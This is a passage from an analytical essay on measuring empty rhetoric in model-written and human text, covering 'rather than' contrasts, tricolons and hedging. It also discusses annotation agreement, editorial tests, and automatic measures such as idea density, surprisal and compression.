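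That figure is imprecise because it depends on a sample of 50 matches. The true precision for 2019 could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%, which would make the rise between sevenfold and fifteenfold. When people checked 20 matches per period, they got precisions of 35% and 75%, which give a ninefold rise. So "X, not Y" almost certainly grew by more than the raw fourfold rise, but we can't be sure it grew faster than "rather than".

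Researchers switching from synonyms to "rather than" could explain only a small part of its increase, roughly less than a tenth. In the table, "rather than" rose by 0.86 per 1,000 words, while "instead of" and "as opposed to" together fell by 0.08.

The share of papers that used "rather than" at least once also rose, from 36% in 2019 to 94% in 2026. No 2019 paper used it more than 12 times. In 2026, 124 papers used it at least 20 times, and one used it 69 times, or about once every 170 words. The best-known chatbot contrast, "It's not X, it's Y", was too rare in these papers for the team to measure, so counting only that form would have missed the change.

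In the team's experiment with model-written papers, three OpenAI models wrote from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from each period, and three Claude models wrote from a subset of about 45 papers per period. The table gives rates per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

| Writer | "rather than", 2019 titles | "X, not Y", 2019 titles | "rather than", 2026 titles | "X, not Y", 2026 titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
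| Original authors (full set) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 | 2.24 | 1.42 |
| Original authors (Claude subset) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1.03 | 0.24 |

The Claude rows show why the date of the baseline matters. Opus 5.5 used "rather than" about ten times as often as the 2019 papers did, but slightly less often than the 2026 papers. Someone who took the 2026 papers as a sample of human writing would conclude that Claude doesn't overuse the phrase. The researchers note that many of the 2026 papers may have been written with the help of similar models, though their test can't show this.

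The two newer GPT models use "rather than" even more than the 2026 papers do, and it appears in every paper they wrote. GPT-6-sol also uses "X, not Y" often, while the Claude models, at least in first drafts, use it about as rarely as the 2019 papers do. So two models can use one form at similar rates and another at very different rates.

GPT-4o used "rather than" more than three times as often when it worked from 2026 titles and abstracts as when it worked from older ones. The same model wrote both sets, so its training can't explain the difference. The newer abstracts may already have been written in this style, and a model that continues from an abstract tends to pick up its wording. Experimenters who want to measure a model's own habits should therefore also check the prompts for the form.

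### Contrasts in other genres

Web articles show a bigger gap, though the evidence comes from industry. Zamaraeva's team summarises a study by Gregory Druck and colleagues at Graphite, who compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine recent models wrote on matching topics. The rate of "corrective framing" in articles by GPT-6 Astra was roughly 12 times the human rate. But this category includes "does not" as well as "rather than" and "not just", so it would count a plain fact such as "The library does not open on Sundays". The figure shows that the model uses more negation than people do, but it is only a rough measure of how much more the model uses contrast.

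For *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of fiction per model from creative writing prompts and divided the frequency of each pattern by its frequency in human text. "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as common in some models as in human text. The ratios for single words were far larger. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, as in human text.

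A ratio like that depends mostly on how rare the word is in human text. For single words, Paech and colleagues took their human frequencies from a general word list, in which names of fictional heroines, such as Elara, hardly appear. If Elara had been twice as frequent in that list, its ratio would have halved with no change in the model. Ratios are more useful when people use the form often enough for the human rate to be stable, and reporting both rates alongside the ratio helps.

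Boggia's Epanorthosis Index is also a ratio, but with a separate human baseline for each genre:

index = model's rate in the genre / human rate in the genre

Boggia counted "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and the split "Not X. Y" in short texts by three Claude models. An index of 1 means the models use these forms as often as people do. The index was 2.2 in oratory, with 33.5 uses per 10,000 words against 14.9 for human speakers. In informal question-and-answer writing it was 0.2, with 1.3 uses against 8.2. The two indices average 1.2, which is close to 1 even though the models differ from people in both genres. Boggia therefore proposes averaging the absolute value of the logarithm of the index, so that overuse in one genre can't cancel out underuse in another.

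The statistical evidence for these results is weak. Boggia tested seven genres, and the two notable results had p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. A strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007, which Boggia acknowledges neither result would meet. The oratory comparison used only 17 passages by models and 19 by people, each a few hundred words long. The human speakers included Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so some of the gap between models and people may reflect changes in oratory since their time.

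Precision is a bigger worry. On Italian text, Boggia's detector had a precision of 0.82 for passages by models but only 0.17 for passages by people, because models tend to use "not X but Y" in its textbook form, while people use the same words for ordinary contrast. Nobody has measured the precision of the English version. If it were the same as the Italian, the index for oratory would rise from 2.2 to about 11 and the index for questions and answers from 0.2 to about 0.8, which would make the first finding much stronger and remove most of the second.

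The press has mostly reported raw counts. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, reports that the financial weekly Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. These figures have no denominator. If Barron's searched twice as many documents in 2025 as in 2024, that alone could explain nearly all of that year's increase. A document with one contrast also counts the same as a document with ten. The series has no human baseline, because it starts after the release of ChatGPT.

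The count is still suggestive, and two of the companies, Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, told Barron's that their communications staff use AI. Schwab, whose wording Barron's had also picked out, said its sentence was written entirely by humans.

### Tricolons and performed hesitancy in essays

There is less evidence about the other forms. Pew Research Center says models list items in threes more often than people do, and that this and other signs of machine writing have become more common across webpages. The most detailed figures come from Bakhshi, who compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four commercial models. All the human essays predate ChatGPT's release. Each model essay answered a question taken from one of the expert essays.

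| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Self-corrections per essay | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Essays that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models wrote nearly twice as many tricolons per essay as the experts, but their essays also had more sentences (105 on average, compared with 93). Per sentence, the models wrote about 1.7 times as many. Individual essays varied a lot. If you picked one model essay and one expert essay at random, the model's would have more tricolons about three times in four.

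Performed hesitancy doubled. The prompt may have contributed, since it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced empty hedging, so ordinary model output might contain more of it. But the instruction could also have increased empty hedging, because a model with no particular doubt to report may respond with "this remains an open question". The human essayists had no such instruction. Running the same prompts without that line would show which effect it had.

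Bakhshi also combined the counts into a score for form-meaning divergence, meant to show how far a text's rhetoric outruns its evidence:

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine uncertainty markers per sentence + 1)

An invented essay of 100 sentences has 20 rhetorical devices, 10 instances of performed hesitancy and 25 genuine markers of uncertainty. Its score is 0.20 × 0.10 / 1.25 = 0.016. The average was 0.017 for the models, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.009 for experts, so this essay would score about the same as a model's.

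In the example, doubling the genuine markers to 50 lowers the score only to 0.013, because the 1 in the denominator outweighs them. Removing all the performed hesitancy lowers it to zero, however many devices remain. Bakhshi's own example of overclaiming, which says sleep loss "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to remember, contains no performed hesitancy, so an essay made up entirely of such sentences would get a perfect score of zero.

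The models' higher average seems to come mainly from performed hesitancy, which they used twice as often as the experts. They also used about 3.4 more tricolons per essay but about 3.3 fewer rhetorical questions. These differences nearly cancel in the total number of devices, so the separate counts are more informative than the combined score.

Another of Bakhshi's measures tests whether writers concentrate rhetorical devices at the difficult points of an argument or spread them evenly. It divides the text into K windows of 50 words and calculates the entropy of the devices' distribution, where p is the share of all devices that falls in a given window:

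evenness = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all windows) / log₂ K

A score of 1 means the devices are spread perfectly evenly across the windows, and 0 means they are all in one window. The models averaged 0.753 and the experts 0.666. Bakhshi concludes that models use devices out of habit, regardless of what the argument needs at that point.

However, the score also depends on the number of devices, so an essay with few of them can't score high even if they are evenly spread. An essay of 1,600 words has 32 windows, and log₂ 32 is 5. If it contains eight devices, the most even arrangement puts each in a different window, which gives an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 and a score of 3/5 = 0.6. With 16 devices, the maximum is 0.8.

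Length has a similar effect, since 16 devices in an essay twice as long can't score above 0.67. The human essays may well have been longer, because the models had a target of 1,500 words, while the whole collection averages roughly 2,700 tokens per text. A fairer test would randomly scatter each essay's devices over its windows many times and compare how clustered the real and random arrangements are.

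All of these counts come from a language model's labels, which Bakhshi didn't fully check against human annotators. Labelling errors matter more if they are more common in some groups than in others, and Boggia's detector shows how much precision can differ between human and model text. Bakhshi also found no significant differences among the four models and suggests that the pattern is common to language models in general. But with only 12 or 13 essays from two of the models, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

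Bakhshi counted only explicit retractions such as "or rather" as self-corrections, so the low figure is consistent with the high rates of contrast in model-written research papers. None of the 20 markers covers "rather than" or "not X but Y", so the model essays could contain many contrasts without affecting the results.

The genres also differ. Bakhshi's experts wrote for magazines such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*. Boggia found no clear difference between models and people in argumentative essays, even for "not X but Y". Self-corrections were also rare in every group. The 75 model essays contain only about 13 (0.17 per essay), compared with 30 in the expert essays, so a few labelling mistakes could noticeably change the comparison.

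## Deciding whether a particular use is empty

A corrected rate measures how often a model writes contrasts, but an editor still has to decide whether to cut a particular one. Four quick tests help: deleting the form, denying the sentence, replacing its topic with another, and restating it plainly. Each test fails in different ways, so it is worth running all four. It also helps to decide first who the reader is and what they already know.

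### Four tests for one sentence

The definition of an empty form suggests a test, which is to delete the words and check whether a claim or a step of the argument is lost. Linguists use a similar test to find which clauses a text depends on. Stede explains in *RST Revisited* that a text often still conveys its main idea after a supporting clause is deleted. One of Stede's examples predicts nice weather, mentions the forecast on the radio, and concludes that a picnic is possible. Without the forecast, the plan is just as clear, but the listener has lost the only reason to believe the prediction. An editor who checks only whether the main idea is still there will therefore end up deleting evidence.

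A statement fails the denial test if nobody in its context would assert the opposite. Martin (2020) applies this test to business plans in *If it is, it is not Really a Strategy Choice*. A plan to be "customer-centric" fails because the opposite, ignoring customers, is "stupid on its face". Vanguard's decision to sell only index funds passes because Fidelity, a rival investment company, did the opposite and prospered. A reminder can fail the test and still be worth writing if someone is likely to forget. In another of Martin's examples, nobody would recommend filing corporate tax returns late, but a company still has to file them on time.

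A sentence can also fail because its denial sounds just as good. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen calls a text unclear if adding or removing a "not" doesn't change how plausible it seems. A reader who reacts the same way to both versions hasn't grasped any claim. The Wikipedia passage describing a Kusama self-portrait as "not a mirror but a portal" does badly on this test, since "not a portal but a mirror" sounds about equally deep.

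Cohen offers this only as a sufficient condition for being unclear, so some unclear texts will pass. The test also misses clear sentences with other faults. One of Cohen's examples is the claim that sex occupies people's minds far more today than a century ago. Someone could easily disagree with that, but it is hard to see how to find out who was right.

The substitution test replaces the topic of a sentence with another, as the library example did with a swimming pool. If the sentence fits both topics equally well, it probably contains little about the original one. "The main cost is staff, not heating" is plausible for a library but doubtful for a heated pool, so it passes. The test can wrongly fail a sentence that is general but useful. "Volunteers tend to drop out after the first winter" would also fit a museum or a food bank, but a council that was counting on volunteers would want to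 know it. The test can also pass an empty sentence, such as "A library is a home for books and the people who love them", which doesn't fit a swimming pool but gives the council no information.

Restatement means putting the sentence in plain words without its most impressive term. Richard Feynman recommended this for school science, in a passage reproduced in *Simon Oxenham quotes physicist Richard Feynman* (2022). He suggested asking pupils who have just learned the word "energy" to describe a dog's motion without it. If they can't, they have learned a definition but no science. Cohen applies a similar standard to academic prose, objecting to sentences that nobody can make clear without turning them into a different statement.

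Restatement can mislead because a kind editor can supply the missing content. "Portal" might become "the painting shows how the artist wants people to see her" or "the painting makes viewers feel they are inside her mind". Having two people restate the sentence separately helps to catch this. If they produce unrelated claims, the content probably came from them. Cohen makes an exception for good poetry, which may resist restatement and still give readers something to think about. Restatement also won't show that a sentence like "It depends" is useless, because the sentence is already plain.

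### Three examples and a harder case

The table applies the tests to one example of each form. The contrast is an invented sentence that Zamaraeva and colleagues showed their annotators, the tricolon is the red car example from Liang and colleagues, and the hedged closing comes from the library answer.

| Test | "accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones" | A car with "style, charm, and adventure" | "the right decision will ultimately depend on the library's own circumstances" |
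|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | We still know the aim is good results | The buyer loses no fact about the car | The council loses no advice |
| Deny it | Nobody aims for unreliable results | A bored buyer might say the car has no charm | A campaigner might say every library should open on Sundays |
| Change the topic | Fits any method | Fits a motorbike or a cruise | Fits a swimming pool |
| Restate it | "Our results are good" | "The car is attractive and fun" | "It depends" |

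All four tests count against the contrast, but the other two examples have some defence under the denial test. Someone could sincerely deny that the car has charm, though both sides would be relying mostly on taste. The campaigner's position has more substance. A government considering one rule for every library would learn something from the claim that no single answer suits them all. The parish council asked about only one library, so the closing is empty for that reader.

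A harder case is the sentence that Zamaraeva's team gave annotators as a legitimate use: "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations". It concerns papers that list several sets of computer hardware. Strictly, deleting the second half loses nothing, because anyone who uses only the largest configuration hasn't added them all up. But another researcher might well add them up, so the contrast passes the denial test. It also passes the substitution test, since it makes sense only for something that papers report in several parts.

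When the tests disagree like this, I'd ask what the reader would have believed without the extra clause. Someone comparing these figures with totals from another study could easily assume that both teams had added up the hardware, and the clause prevents that mistake. For a reader who wouldn't have assumed this, the clause is redundant, though it isn't really phrased as an insight.

### How far readers agree

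Most of the evidence on how people judge single uses comes from Zamaraeva's study and concerns annoyance with "rather than". Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses: 248 from 2019 papers, 652 from 2026 papers, and 100 from papers that used the phrase at least 35 times. They saw the uses in random order, each with the sentences immediately before and after it, and with no sign of where it came from. They could label a use annoying, legitimate, unsure, or garbled if the extracted text was unreadable. Their instructions were to go with their reaction and not to work out why.

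The first annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The second found 8.3% and 0% annoying. Both judged the newer papers worse, but they rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Excluding garbled items, the first annotator marked 91 uses as annoying and the second marked 66, but both marked only 19 of the same uses.

Cohen's kappa for these labels is only 0.18. The calculation shows why raw agreement would be misleading. Of 989 readable uses, 19 annoyed both annotators and 851 annoyed neither, so they agreed on 870, or 88%. But two people who each find fewer than one use in ten annoying would agree on about 85% by luck, because most uses annoy nobody. That gives

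kappa = (0.88 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.18

after carrying the unrounded figures through. The 19 shared uses are still about three times as many as luck would produce, so the two readers had something in common.

The two annotators seem to have objected to different uses of "rather than". Of the uses that annoyed the second annotator, 71% did not annoy the first, so the second wasn't just more tolerant. The uses that annoyed the first annotator more often began a sentence with "Rather than" (15%, against 3% of the uses that annotator accepted). Those that annoyed the second more often contrasted two adjectives, as in "implicit rather than explicit".

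Both annotators are authors of the paper and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. The sources were hidden, so they couldn't apply that expectation to sentences they knew were recent, but the expectation may have made them more alert to the phrase in general. A 2026 sentence may also be recognisable from its topic. The annotation page's example of an annoying use was the one about "inaccurate, unreliable" results, which may have led them to look for absurd alternatives.

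The results depend a lot on who the reader is. A third member of the team labelled 51 of the same uses and found 12 of the 16 from 2019 annoying, and 17 of the 26 from the random 2026 sample. A study with only that reader would have found no sign of a change since 2019. The researchers report these labels in an appendix but don't use them in the main results.

Annoyance also differs from emptiness. Readers can be annoyed by an informative contrast if they have just read several others, and they can miss an empty one when skimming. Liang and colleagues asked about emptiness more directly, recruiting 1,200 people and having ten of them judge, for each of 30 scenarios, whether an assistant's answer contained empty rhetoric. Agreement was no better, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters) of 0.18. That study used whole answers and raters from the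 general public, so the figures match partly by coincidence, but neither study suggests that one person's judgment can settle a case.

### What went with annoyance

To find out what the annoying uses had in common, Zamaraeva's team had GPT-6-sol rate how favourably each writer presented the chosen option and the rejected one, on a scale from −2 to +2, without seeing the annotators' labels. In "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", for example, the writer praises the chosen option and disparages the rejected one. The average gap between the two ratings was 2.2 points in uses the first annotator labelled annoying and 0.9 in those labelled legitimate. With the second annotator's labels, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9.

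Part of that difference comes from sentences in which writers prefer the option they rejected, since these seldom annoyed anyone. Without them, the gaps were 2.4 and 1.9 for the first annotator and 2.3 and 1.9 for the second. Disparaging the alternative is therefore associated with annoyance, but most legitimate contrasts also disparage it, so an editor couldn't pick out the bad ones by this alone. In a second check, a Claude model gave similar ratings, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's taste.

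Straw men were also associated with annoyance. Four coders identified them by judging whether any competent author would defend the rejected alternative, which is close to the denial test. They found this difficult. Of the same 151 uses, one coder counted 7 straw men and another 42, and kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. An editor who uses the denial test can expect colleagues to disagree with some of the results.

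Two of these coders had never judged annoyance. They saw a straw man 34% of the time in uses that had annoyed the first annotator, and 18% of the time in uses the first annotator had accepted. When the first annotator judged both annoyance and straw men, the figures were 71% and 12%. The researchers rightly didn't count this larger difference as evidence, because people who find a sentence annoying may then look for a reason.

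The third property was disavowal. In a separate set of 398 uses from human-written and GPT-written papers, disavowals annoyed the first annotator 52% of the time, compared with 9% for other uses. The figures for the second annotator were 21% and 5%. In the main sample, the second annotator's difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Two language models identified the disavowals, and their labels agreed only moderately with the first annotator's.

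Disavowals may also explain why the first annotator found more uses annoying in revised drafts by two Claude models (23%) than in the same models' first drafts (10%). The revised drafts contained more disavowals, and most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for that. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one reader's labels of 160 uses. Still, an annoying use isn't necessarily empty, since readers can learn from a disavowal exactly how far to trust a result.

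Several likely explanations for the annoyance had little support. The annotators did not find uses more annoying when another contrast was nearby or when the displayed text contained other words typical of chatbots. Their annoyance was also not simply a reaction to prose that seemed machine-written. The first annotator's annoyance was unrelated to whether other passages from the same paper seemed machine-written, and the second's was only weakly related.

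Two other readers, who didn't know what the team was testing, judged whether short passages came from a person or a model. They were more likely to suspect a model if the passage contained "rather than", but they did no better than chance at distinguishing GPT-written passages from passages written in 2019. A writer may therefore lose a reader's trust by using the phrase, even when the contrast is a good one.

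### From single uses to whole papers

Suppose each use annoys a given reader with probability p, whatever the other uses are like. The chance that none of k uses annoys the reader is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one annoying use = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At the first annotator's rate of 0.115, the chance that at least one use annoys the reader is 52% for six uses (1 − 0.885^6) and 62% for eight. Starting from eight uses, halving either the number of uses or the share that annoy would lower the chance to just under 40%.

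The researchers estimate that a paper in the 2026 collection has, on average, a 51% chance of annoying the reader. They applied the formula to each paper's own count and then averaged the results. Applying it to the mean count of eight uses would give 62%. That is higher because each further use adds less to the chance than the one before, since a paper with many uses has probably annoyed the reader already. For example, two papers with 2 and 14 uses also average eight, but their chances are 22% and 82%, which average 52%. The real counts are similarly uneven. Half of the papers have six uses or fewer, 6% have none, and a small number with dozens raise the mean.

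The same method gives 42% for the second annotator. That may be too high, because the formula assumes that annoying uses are scattered at random, but the second annotator's were concentrated in certain papers, which leaves more papers with none. Both estimates also assume that people read as the annotators did, with every "rather than" highlighted. Someone looking up a result in a paper would probably notice fewer of them.

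### Designing a better annotation study

Two raters are too few for judgments this subjective. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many people should rate each item to give a reliable comparison. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings and from 40 to 100 for another dataset, DICES. Nobody has done this calculation for emptiness. Ten raters per item, as in Liang's study, seems a sensible start, and the results should include the spread of ratings as well as the majority verdict.

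Raters also need the whole text, because an alternative that looks absurd in a three-sentence extract may be a reply to something on the previous page. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors read each text in full and gave an overall verdict before marking any words. Each article took them 10 to 15 minutes at $35 to $45 an hour, or roughly $6 to $11 per reading. At that rate, ten readings each of 50 articles would cost about $3,000 to $5,600.

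The raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a text, or see anyone else's verdict. In a second study by Liang's team, people saw a language model's reasoning before saying whether they agreed with its judgment. On empty rhetoric, 96% of the individual answers agreed with the model, but the researchers acknowledge that seeing its reasoning probably influenced people. It is also better to have one group apply the four tests and a different group give overall impressions, because one person's two judgments can match closely, as they did in the straw-man results.

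Finally, annotators should see some items twice without being told. Zamaraeva's team repeated 80 items for each of two annotators, who gave the same label 76% and 84% of the time. But these repeats came from the same batch as the originals, and the bigger change was between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. For a paper with eight uses, that raises the chance of at least one annoying use from 37% to 57%. Repeating some items across sessions would help show whether the annotator's judgment had changed or the second batch was worse.

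## Measuring information from words and probabilities

Careful annotation is slow and costly, so anyone checking thousands of answers will want a program to score them. Several simple measures need only the text, or the text and a small language model. Psychologists and linguists developed most of these measures to study reading, memory and style, but empty forms can score well on all of them.

### Idea density and specificity

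Idea density is a count of propositions divided by length:

idea density = propositions / words

A proposition is roughly a verb with its subject and objects, or a description that could be true or false on its own. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" contains five propositions: the mare has a nose, the mare is old, the mare is gray, the nose is large, and the nose is very large. The sentence has nine words, so its density is 5/9, or about 0.56 propositions per word.

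*Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008) estimates idea density without interpreting the sentence. The program counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals, then adjusts the total. For example, it ignores articles and "is" before an adjective, and counts "may have been singing" as one proposition. This assumes that each remaining word adds a proposition and that all propositions are worth the same.

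Specificity is the amount and precision of detail. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, introduced a simple version for company reports:

specificity ratio = words in names of people, organisations and places, dates, durations, percentages and sums of money / all words

This assumes that such details are relevant and true. Hand counts for four invented sentences show how both measures go wrong.

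| Sentence | Idea density | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The software is robust, scalable and transformative. | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0/7 = 0 |
| The software cut the error rate by 40 percent. | 3/9 = 0.33 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| This is not a course, it is a journey. | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0/9 = 0 |
| On 4 March, Anna Hill of Leeds called the software transformative. | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

The tricolon has the highest idea density because its three adjectives and the "and" all count. The false contrast has the same idea density as the only measured result. Specificity ranks the measured result above both, but it gives the highest score to the sentence that names Anna Hill, whose name and home town tell us nothing about the software. The ratio also gives zero to "The main cost is staff, not heating", even though the parish council could use that information.

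Rewording a hedge can change a sentence's idea density without changing its meaning. "Perhaps the drug works" scores 2/4 and "The drug may work" scores 1/4, because the rules count adverbs but not modal verbs.

Brown and colleagues tested the program on 80 transcripts of people recalling the morning of 11 September 2001. Its counts correlated at 0.97 with those of two human raters working together. Longer transcripts contain more propositions, which raises the correlation, but the result is still good evidence that the program counts propositions much as people do. It isn't evidence that the count measures information. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* compared idea density with another measure of how much meaning people's speech contained and found almost no relationship in a sample of 30 (r = 0.05).

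A high idea density may mean that the writer expects readers to know a lot already. Covington (2009) found the measure promising for separating introductory texts from advanced ones, and explained that people can handle more ideas per word when the ideas are familiar. A specialist might therefore learn less from a dense text than a beginner would from a sparser one.

Scores for short texts are also poor evidence of a writer's habits. The *CPIDR 5.1 User Manual* (Covington, 2012) explains that the program's later version reports a 95% confidence interval based on the standard error of a proportion. At a density of 0.5, the interval is about ±0.04 for 500 words and ±0.22 for 20 words. Density also varies with genre, so the comparison needs a human baseline in the same genre, as it does for counts of contrasts.

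Different language models can rank the same texts very differently by specificity ratio. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models the seven categories and the formula, and had them score 1,946 calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. On average, the rankings from two models correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.85 for sentiment, which is a much vaguer idea. These were cheap models from late 2025, working without tools on about 3,900 words at a time. Newer models in the study agreed better, but still not closely. An ordinary program that finds names and numbers will also make mistakes, but it will apply the same rules to every text.

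A list of names and numbers also misses some kinds of precision. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026) points out that replacing "software" with "nginx", the name of a web server, makes a sentence more specific. Programs trained on human ratings can learn such differences, but *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) notes that earlier ones, trained on news or classroom discussions, did badly on other text. In *Granuscore* (2026), longer sentences tended to be more specific, most strongly on Twitter, so a trained program might give padded sentences higher scores.

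Specificity seems to measure something readers value. The 2018 team trained one chatbot on data without general sentences and another on data without short sentences. Raters found the first chatbot's replies more informative in 39% of comparisons and the second's in 29%, and the rest were ties.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

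A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers take them from a language model. The mean over a text is the usual summary. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, also compare ways to measure its variation, including these two, where N is the number of words:

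variance = sum of (surprisal − mean)² / N

local variation = sum of (surprisal − previous word's surprisal)² / (N − 1)

Suppose four words have surprisals of 1, 1, 5 and 5 bits, and another four have 1, 5, 1 and 5. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, but the local variation (the mean squared difference between consecutive surprisals) is 5.3 for the first and 16 for the second. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) argues that such changes within a text help separate machine writing from human writing, and that the mean and variance don't capture them.

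Using surprisal to measure information assumes that the model's probabilities match the reader's expectations and that unexpected words are informative. The measure works well for some empty forms. After "warm, welcoming and", the word "inviting" is easy to predict and adds little. But "The library closes at marmalade" has a much higher surprisal than "The library closes at noon" and doesn't tell the reader when the library closes. Typing errors and random words raise surprisal in the same way. Surprisal also doesn't measure truth. If 37 people came on Sunday, a model without access to the records will assign about the same surprisal to "37 people came" as to "39 people came".

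We can bring the model's predictions closer to a particular reader's by putting what the reader already has, such as the council's question and its last minutes, before the answer. Sentences that repeat the minutes then become easier to predict, but odd wording will still be hard to predict.

Wording alone can shift mean surprisal. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 rewrite 496 news articles, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none. The rewrites were 2.7% shorter on average. If the facts stayed the same, a measure of content per word should have risen by nearly 3%, but mean surprisal fell by 6.5%. The study relied on the prompt to keep the content constant, so the model may have dropped some facts, but it also changed the style considerably, using longer and rarer words in more predictable places.

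One of their results is more favorable to the measure. Surprisal tended to fall less in articles that the model had shortened more, as we would expect if cutting words left more information in each remaining word.

Researchers disagree about whether less predictable text carries more information or less. Meister and colleagues treat less probable words as more informative. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* cites their work but takes higher average token entropy as a sign of lower information density. Token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's probabilities. Each interpretation fits some texts, since a new fact and a rambling sentence can both be hard to predict. Anyone who reports a surprisal score should therefore say whether they count higher or lower as better, and why.

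### Compressibility

A compression program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings of characters with references to earlier ones. The measure is

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

so a text of 3,000 bytes that shrinks to 1,500 has a ratio of 0.5, and a lower ratio means more repetition. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared human and model continuations of the same texts, all between 466 and 489 words long. The models' continuations were more compressible. Documents made of randomly chosen words were the least compressible of all, so a high ratio is clearly no guarantee of content.

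Using the ratio to measure information assumes that repeated content shows up as repeated characters. "Warm, welcoming and inviting" repeats an idea in three different words, so gzip can barely compress it. A bus timetable repeats the same strings on every line but is still useful. Hadad and colleagues say that compression doesn't measure meaning or quality.

The results also depend on text length. In the continuations, the models' text became steadily more compressible after about 20 sentences, while the compression ratio of the human text levelled off. In short social media posts, the models' text was slightly less compressible than people's. The measure therefore works poorly for chatbot answers of a paragraph or two.

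*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) extends the argument from repetition. It finds less variety in models' four-word phrases than in people's and concludes that a person is likely to express more ideas than a model within a fixed word limit. That may be true, but varied phrasing doesn't prove it, because a writer can make one point in many different phrases.

### Length beyond a sufficient answer

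For some questions, we know how short a good answer can be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts that need only a few words or one line of code, each with a minimal sufficient answer. Their score is

excess = max(0, length of the response − length of the minimal answer)

in characters. If the question is the capital of Australia, the minimal answer is "Canberra", with 8 characters, so a reply of 120 characters scores 112. The median excess differed about tenfold across 76 models.

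Unlike the other measures, this one uses the minimal answer as a standard for what the reader needed. But "Sydney" also gets a perfect score of zero, because the benchmark is designed to leave correctness to other tests. The method also needs questions with an agreed short answer, and the council's question about Sundays doesn't have one.

A long answer can still leave out what the reader needs. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) examined answers to questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer hardware. It classed 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the answers the original askers had accepted. Yet 49% of the models' answers left out something that the accepted answer covered, which shortening them would not have fixed.

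### Comparing the measures with editors' judgments

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* tested automatic measures against the judgments of professional readers. The researchers first asked 19 people, mostly from writing, linguistics and computer science, to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. Nine mentioned relevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five information density. The researchers grouped the answers into seven codes.

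Three copy-editors then labelled 150 news articles, some written by people, and 100 short answers to search queries. After giving their overall verdict, the editors highlighted the passages to which a code applied. The table shows their agreement as Gwet's AC1, which is similar to kappa but less affected when one label is much more common than the other.

| Code | Typical problem | Agreement (AC1) | Linked to the overall verdict mainly in |
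|---|---|---|---|
| Density | many words, little information | 0.55 | news |
| Relevance | off the point | 0.24 | news |
| Factuality | false or misleading | 0.75 | search answers |
| Bias | one-sided, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.73 | news |
| Structure | repetitive or formulaic | 0.15 | search answers |
| Coherence | hard to follow | 0.51 | news |
| Tone | awkward, wordy or wrong for the occasion | 0.24 | news |

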